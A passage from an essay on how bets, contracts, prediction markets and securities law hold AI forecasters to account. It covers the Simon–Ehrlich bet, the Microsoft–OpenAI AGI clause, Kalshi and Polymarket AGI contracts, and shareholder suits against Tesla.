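Julian Simon's victory over Paul Ehrlich shows how much a result can depend on the dates. In 1980 Ehrlich bet Simon that the inflation-adjusted price of $1,000 worth of five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) would rise over ten years. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet began at the end of a decade of high commodity prices, and a deep recession followed, so the result was weaker proof that human ingenuity beats scarcity than many people thought. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski checked other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham wrote in 2011 that if the bet had run until then, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

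Caplan's winning streak is also partly due to the end date of one bet. He had bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, a date he discussed on Econlib in 2016, after Britain had voted to leave. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so his opponents lost by a month even though they had foreseen something that most people thought very unlikely.

The result of an AI bet can depend on its deadline. If Litt and Besiroglu had chosen the end of 2025, Litt would have won with the same reasoning he had in March 2025, and people might now cite the bet as a warning against hype.

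### Bad luck, bad reasoning and early concession

Litt could have given Besiroglu a 20% chance of winning, accepted the bet and been perfectly calibrated. To show that he reasoned badly, a critic needs evidence about what he knew or could have known at the time, and his own account supplies some. He judged the models as he would a person, in whom great knowledge without good research would suggest a deep deficiency. But in March 2025 it would have been hard for anyone to know how quickly the models would improve at research.

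The case against Barnett's reasoning is much stronger, and Barnett made it himself. He could have found the trends and the flaws in the tests in April 2022, so his reasoning would have been just as bad if AI progress had then stalled and he had won. Caplan's reasoning falls somewhere in between. He sensibly started from the record of earlier technologies, but he gave too little weight to the evidence about AI itself. He granted that a D was impressive "in some sense" for a machine, yet still expected AI to take years to reach an A.

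Winners need the same check. The stakes show only that Besiroglu's probability was probably above 25% and Litt's below it. If their probabilities were 30% and 20%, the outcome favours Besiroglu by only 1.5 to 1. If they were 60% and 10%, it favours him by 6 to 1. Besiroglu's record is more interesting than either ratio suggests, because he lost a bet as a sceptic in 2023, then bet the other way, and seems to have learned from the loss. It is hard to see that kind of learning in the record of someone who has never lost a bet.

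Barnett and Litt also deserve credit for conceding early. If Litt still saw a 5% chance of winning in August 2026, conceding cost him about $50 on average (5% of the $1,000 difference between winning and losing), plus a few years' interest on $750. But it let the public learn in 2026 rather than 2030 that a well-informed sceptic had changed his mind, and why. Conceding early also makes a bettor's record look worse for a while, since a more stubborn bettor in the same position could still call the bet open. Anyone who counts settled bets should therefore record when the bettor conceded and whether the condition had been met by then.

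A concession can also turn out to be premature. To allow for this, one of the people who beat Barnett kept the option to reverse the payment if the world turned out unexpectedly well. He accepted the money in 2023 and planned to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

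## Contracts, markets and securities law as checks on AI forecasts

Barnett, Caplan and Litt had to answer for their forecasts because they had agreed to bet on them. Musk avoided this by not replying to Marcus. Money can also depend on a forecast when the forecaster does not want to bet. Companies sign contracts whose terms depend on how AI develops, traders can put a price on a claim without asking the person who made it, and shareholders can sue a company that misled them.

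### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing. Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when AGI existed. Willison (2026) follows what became of this condition in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

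Microsoft and OpenAI's contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether physical work counts, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it described AGI differently, as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one person. An AI that did most office jobs competently but excelled at none might meet the first definition and fail the second.

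In 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's website, which gave the six directors of its nonprofit the power to determine when the company had "attained AGI". Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought this an unusual decision for a board but saw no legal obstacle. He thought it could lead to a "big dispute", since Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the nonprofit's mission. The arrangement let OpenAI decide when Microsoft lost valuable rights under their contract. Microsoft also couldn't know who would be on the board when it made that decision, because its members could change. Of the six directors in 2023, only Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo are on the board that OpenAI's *Our structure* lists today.

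A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by profit. Willison quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test protected Microsoft, but it has little to do with matching human ability, since a company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that was far from AGI. It also wasn't fully objective, because someone would have had to judge whether a system could generate profits it had not yet earned.

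In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue and would stop once the panel confirmed AGI. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, that is about $2.6 billion a year. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a strong reason to object, which is why they needed a neutral panel. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use.

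The heads of both companies had played down the term "AGI", which their contract relied on. According to The Decoder, Altman had called it "not a super useful term" that August, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had been dismissive of companies that award themselves AGI milestones.

According to a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) on 27 February 2026, the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment under which OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

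| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

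Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force. They are probably right, although the announcement doesn't mention AGI, and the right to research methods could in principle still depend on AGI. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived. A formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel under the 2025 terms, with billions of dollars at stake, but under the new terms it would not have changed the payments.

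Although a contract can therefore make a company pay or hand over its technology, it can't make two companies agree on whether AGI has arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI had good lawyers, inside knowledge and a strong incentive to define the term, yet they replaced it with dates. Those dates reveal little about when either company expects AGI, because Microsoft also gave up its exclusive licence and stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI in the same deal. Outsiders can't tell how much each side valued a fixed end date.

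### What a market contract on AGI pays for

Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, runs a market headed "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" The rule is narrower than the heading. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the longest contract pays out if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029". In April 2026, a contract that would pay $1 cost 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents for before 2028 and 44 cents for before 2030.

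The official record, in *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) from the CFTC, the US regulator of such exchanges, lists the contract under the more accurate title "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Like Kevin Roose's prediction that a company would claim AGI, this is easy to check against a press release. But most readers want to know whether AGI will be achieved, and the price only reflects whether traders expect OpenAI to claim it. OpenAI could claim AGI too early, or build it and call it something else. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said they will define their planned "AI researcher" when they get there, and won't try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The contract also pays nothing if another company builds AGI first.

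The price also depends on what OpenAI would gain from the announcement. Until late April 2026, an announcement might have saved it billions of dollars in payments to Microsoft. Once the payments no longer depended on an announcement, traders should have considered an early one slightly less likely, even though the technology had not changed.

The three prices together imply a fairly steady yearly chance of an announcement, so traders evidently didn't expect one in any particular year. The market put the chance of no announcement before 2027 at 85%. In that case, the chance of one during 2027 is 11/85, or 13%. If there is still none by the end of 2027, the chance over the next two years is 18/74, or 24%, which is again about 13% a year.

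A rival exchange, Polymarket, has a similar contract. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* put its price at 12% in early June 2026. Much of the difference from Kalshi's 15% in April could reflect the shorter time left rather than a loss of confidence. If the chance were spread evenly over time, 15% from late April through December would fall to about 13% from June.

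### Who decides the outcome

Brockman's remark shows how hard it can be to settle even a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. Someone who had bet on an announcement could argue that the company's president had declared AGI in public, and someone who had bet against it could answer that an opinion isn't an announcement. The second argument is stronger under Kalshi's rule, which requires OpenAI itself to announce AGI, than under Polymarket's 2025 contract, which, as reproduced by Struct, also accepted an announcement by "an official representative of the company".

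Kalshi makes the final decision on how its contracts settle. Its terms for another AI contract let it review an outcome "at its sole discretion" before it pays. In a filing on a further contract, Kalshi also reserves the right to name a new source for the result and to change the specifications after trading has begun. These powers are useful if a source disappears, but they also leave traders betting partly on how the exchange will use them.

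Polymarket uses a system called UMA to decide results. An approved user proposes a result, which stands unless someone disputes it. If the dispute continues, people who own UMA's digital token vote on it. This prevents the exchange from deciding in its own favour, but a voter may have money on the contract. ClearMarket gives the 2026 contract a grade of C because it relies on several sources and has no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

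On play-money markets such as Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually decides how it resolves, so people can ask about things that no regulated exchange would list. In *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, the creator wanted to count weaker signals than an outright claim, such as OpenAI treating a model as exempt from Microsoft's licence. The creator said that "hint at" could not be defined in advance, and promised to judge it subjectively and not to trade. That question is closer to what people want to know than Kalshi's, but traders have to trust the judgement of one person, who risks only a reputation on the site.

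Real money gives traders a better reason to do research, but it also attracts people who already know the answer. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Bets on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million. A contract on an OpenAI announcement is especially exposed to insider trading because a handful of people at the company decide whether and when to make the announcement. Their trades would make the price more accurate, but other traders would lose money to them and might stop taking part.

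### Why a price for 2030 is hard to read

A trader who buys a contract in 2026 may have to wait until the end of 2029 for the money. Suppose the exchange pays no interest and the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. At that rate, 87 cents would grow to $1 in three years and eight months, so even someone who is certain that OpenAI won't claim AGI by the deadline should pay no more than 87 cents for a "No" contract. If everyone were certain, the price of "Yes" could stay at 13 cents, and a reader would mistake it for a 13% chance.

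The same calculation shows what a trader had to believe to profit at Kalshi's April prices, ignoring fees:

| Announcement before | Price of Yes | Buy Yes only if the chance is above | Buy No only if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| 2028 | 26% | 28% | 21% |
| 2030 | 44% | 51% | 35% |

For the last contract, anyone who put the chance between 35% and 51% had no reason to trade, so the price of 44% could have been several points off without giving them a reason to correct it. The upper limit is really slightly below 51%, because a "Yes" buyer gets paid as soon as OpenAI makes the announcement. An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi has done. The problem disappears near a deadline. In the last trades on Polymarket's 2025 contract, "No" sold for 99.9 cents.

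Play-money markets also discourage long-term bets, even though play money earns no interest. A Manifold user who puts points into a question about 2030 can't use them on questions that settle next month.

A few traders can also move the price in a small market. Polymarket's 2025 contract on AGI had 1,000 traders and a total volume of $358,000, less than a twentieth of the amount bet on that one model release.

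Despite these faults, a market removes several of the usual excuses for not betting. The terms are already written, the exchange holds the money, and nobody has to negotiate with an opponent. In April 2026, anyone who was sure that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2029 could have bought contracts that would more than double their money if they were right. But nobody has to trade, and forecasters who stay out lose no money when their predictions fail. The price is most useful to everyone else, as a baseline for judging confident claims.

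### What US securities law protects

Securities law covers people who would never bet, because it applies to any company that sells shares. Investors can sue if they lost money because a company made a false or misleading statement about something important, but not just because a forecast turned out wrong.

In 1995 Congress gave forecasts special protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Companies had complained that shareholders sued whenever a forecast failed and the share price fell, which discouraged companies from publishing forecasts. The Act's safe harbour blocks a private suit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as such and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also blocks the suit if investors can't prove the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

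Either defence is enough on its own. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has held that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant if the warnings are good enough. A company could therefore escape a shareholder suit over a forecast its head didn't believe, although the government's regulator could still act. The Brier score does almost the opposite, since it penalizes anyone who states a probability they don't believe.

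Courts protect vague optimism even when a company attaches no warnings to it. They call it puffery, and reason that no sensible investor relies on a statement such as "we are very excited about our progress". A CEO who says that AGI is "coming soon" therefore takes less legal risk than one who says the company will have it by June 2028.

The law doesn't protect false statements about the present. "Our cars will drive themselves next year" is a forecast, but "our cars can already drive themselves" is a claim of fact, and the outcome of many disputes depends on which of the two a sentence contains.

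### The suits against Tesla

In 2017 Tesla said it was on track to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and it fell far short. Shareholders sued, arguing that "on track" described the factory's present state. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit because it considered a statement that a company is on track to reach a goal to be part of the forecast. An AI company that says it is on track to build AGI could rely on the same reasoning.

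In February 2023, shareholders sued Tesla and Musk, alleging that they had exaggerated how well the company's self-driving technology worked and how soon the cars would drive themselves. In September 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case but allowed the shareholders to file a revised complaint. She treated the statements about timing as forecasts within the safe harbour, and found that the shareholders had not adequately shown that the other statements were false or that the defendants knew it.

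When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge considers only whether the complaint, if its facts are true, describes a breach of the law, so the dismissal doesn't mean that Musk's dates were reasonable. Musk could be wrong for years about when self-driving cars would arrive and still win, because the legal question is whether he deceived investors, not how well he forecast.

### A company's first sale of shares

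The safe harbour does not cover an initial public offering, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. At that point, investors know the least about the company and have no record of its earlier forecasts. The exclusion applied to Anthropic when it filed its Form S-1 in October 2026.

Such a document is also subject to a stricter law, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets investors who lose money on the shares sue the company over an important false statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The filing's figure for Claude's share of the company's code is a statement of fact, so even an honest mistake could be expensive. Amodei faced no comparable liability when he made his prediction about code in an interview.

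Even in a prospectus, a forecast carries less legal risk than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can still break the law if the speaker didn't believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if it leaves out something about its basis that a reasonable investor would need to know. If Amodei's prediction had appeared in a prospectus, its failure alone would not have made Anthropic liable. Investors would have had a much better case if the company had left out internal figures showing that AI's share of the code was rising too slowly to meet the prediction. Courts can also excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, under an older judge-made doctrine.

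In practice, companies may respond by making fewer forecasts rather than better ones. A company can easily avoid being sued over a prediction by leaving it out of the prospectus, and once its shares are trading, the safe harbour generally covers its later forecasts. Securities law also doesn't apply to most of the debate about AI, because a commentator who says that AGI is decades away, or that it will kill everyone by 2030, has no shareholders to mislead.

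### Shares and careers as backing

People who own shares in an AI company, or work for one, can say that they have already backed their forecast, and the sums are large. According to OpenAI, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% of the company after its reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit's 26% was worth about $130 billion, so the 47% was worth about $235 billion.

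But as Tabarrok argued, investments reveal only coarse beliefs. OpenAI's nonprofit has something closer to a dated bet, a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year. The price could rise that far because of a very profitable product that was not AGI, or fail to do so after AGI arrived because competition kept profits down.

Shareholders can also profit from a forecast they don't believe. If someone with $1 million in shares makes a prediction that raises the price by 10% and can sell at once, they gain $100,000 whether or not the prediction comes true. A bet pays only if the forecast is right. Owning shares is better evidence that forecasters believe their predictions when they can't sell until after the predicted date, and an owner who is selling heavily while predicting a boom deserves some suspicion. An investor who has bet on a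 fall in AI shares has an incentive to talk them down.

Some people who expect AGI have treated shares as irrelevant. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an August 2018 email in which Altman told Musk that he didn't plan to take any equity in OpenAI. He wrote that if the company seemed unlikely to build AGI but likely to build "something valuable", "then maybe I'd want equity then". The attached terms advised investors to think of their money as a donation, since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". On that view, owning no shares is consistent with a strong belief in AGI, though it is also consistent with wanting to look impartial.

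Musk's choices that year are better evidence of his beliefs, though not about AGI. In December 2018 he wrote that, without a dramatic change in its execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." He had already left its board, and Altman later reminded him that he had turned down equity when OpenAI set up its profit-making arm. OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, so refusing the equity probably cost him a fortune. His actions were consistent with his forecast, though he may have had other reasons for refusing, including his objections to the profit-making structure. A grader couldn't count the forecast as a miss, because OpenAI's resources changed dramatically once Microsoft invested.

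A career choice is good evidence that someone believes in a short AI timeline only if it would make little sense on a long one, such as giving up a pension or a degree because they think they won't have time to use it. Even then, it shows that the person is sincere but not whether they are right.
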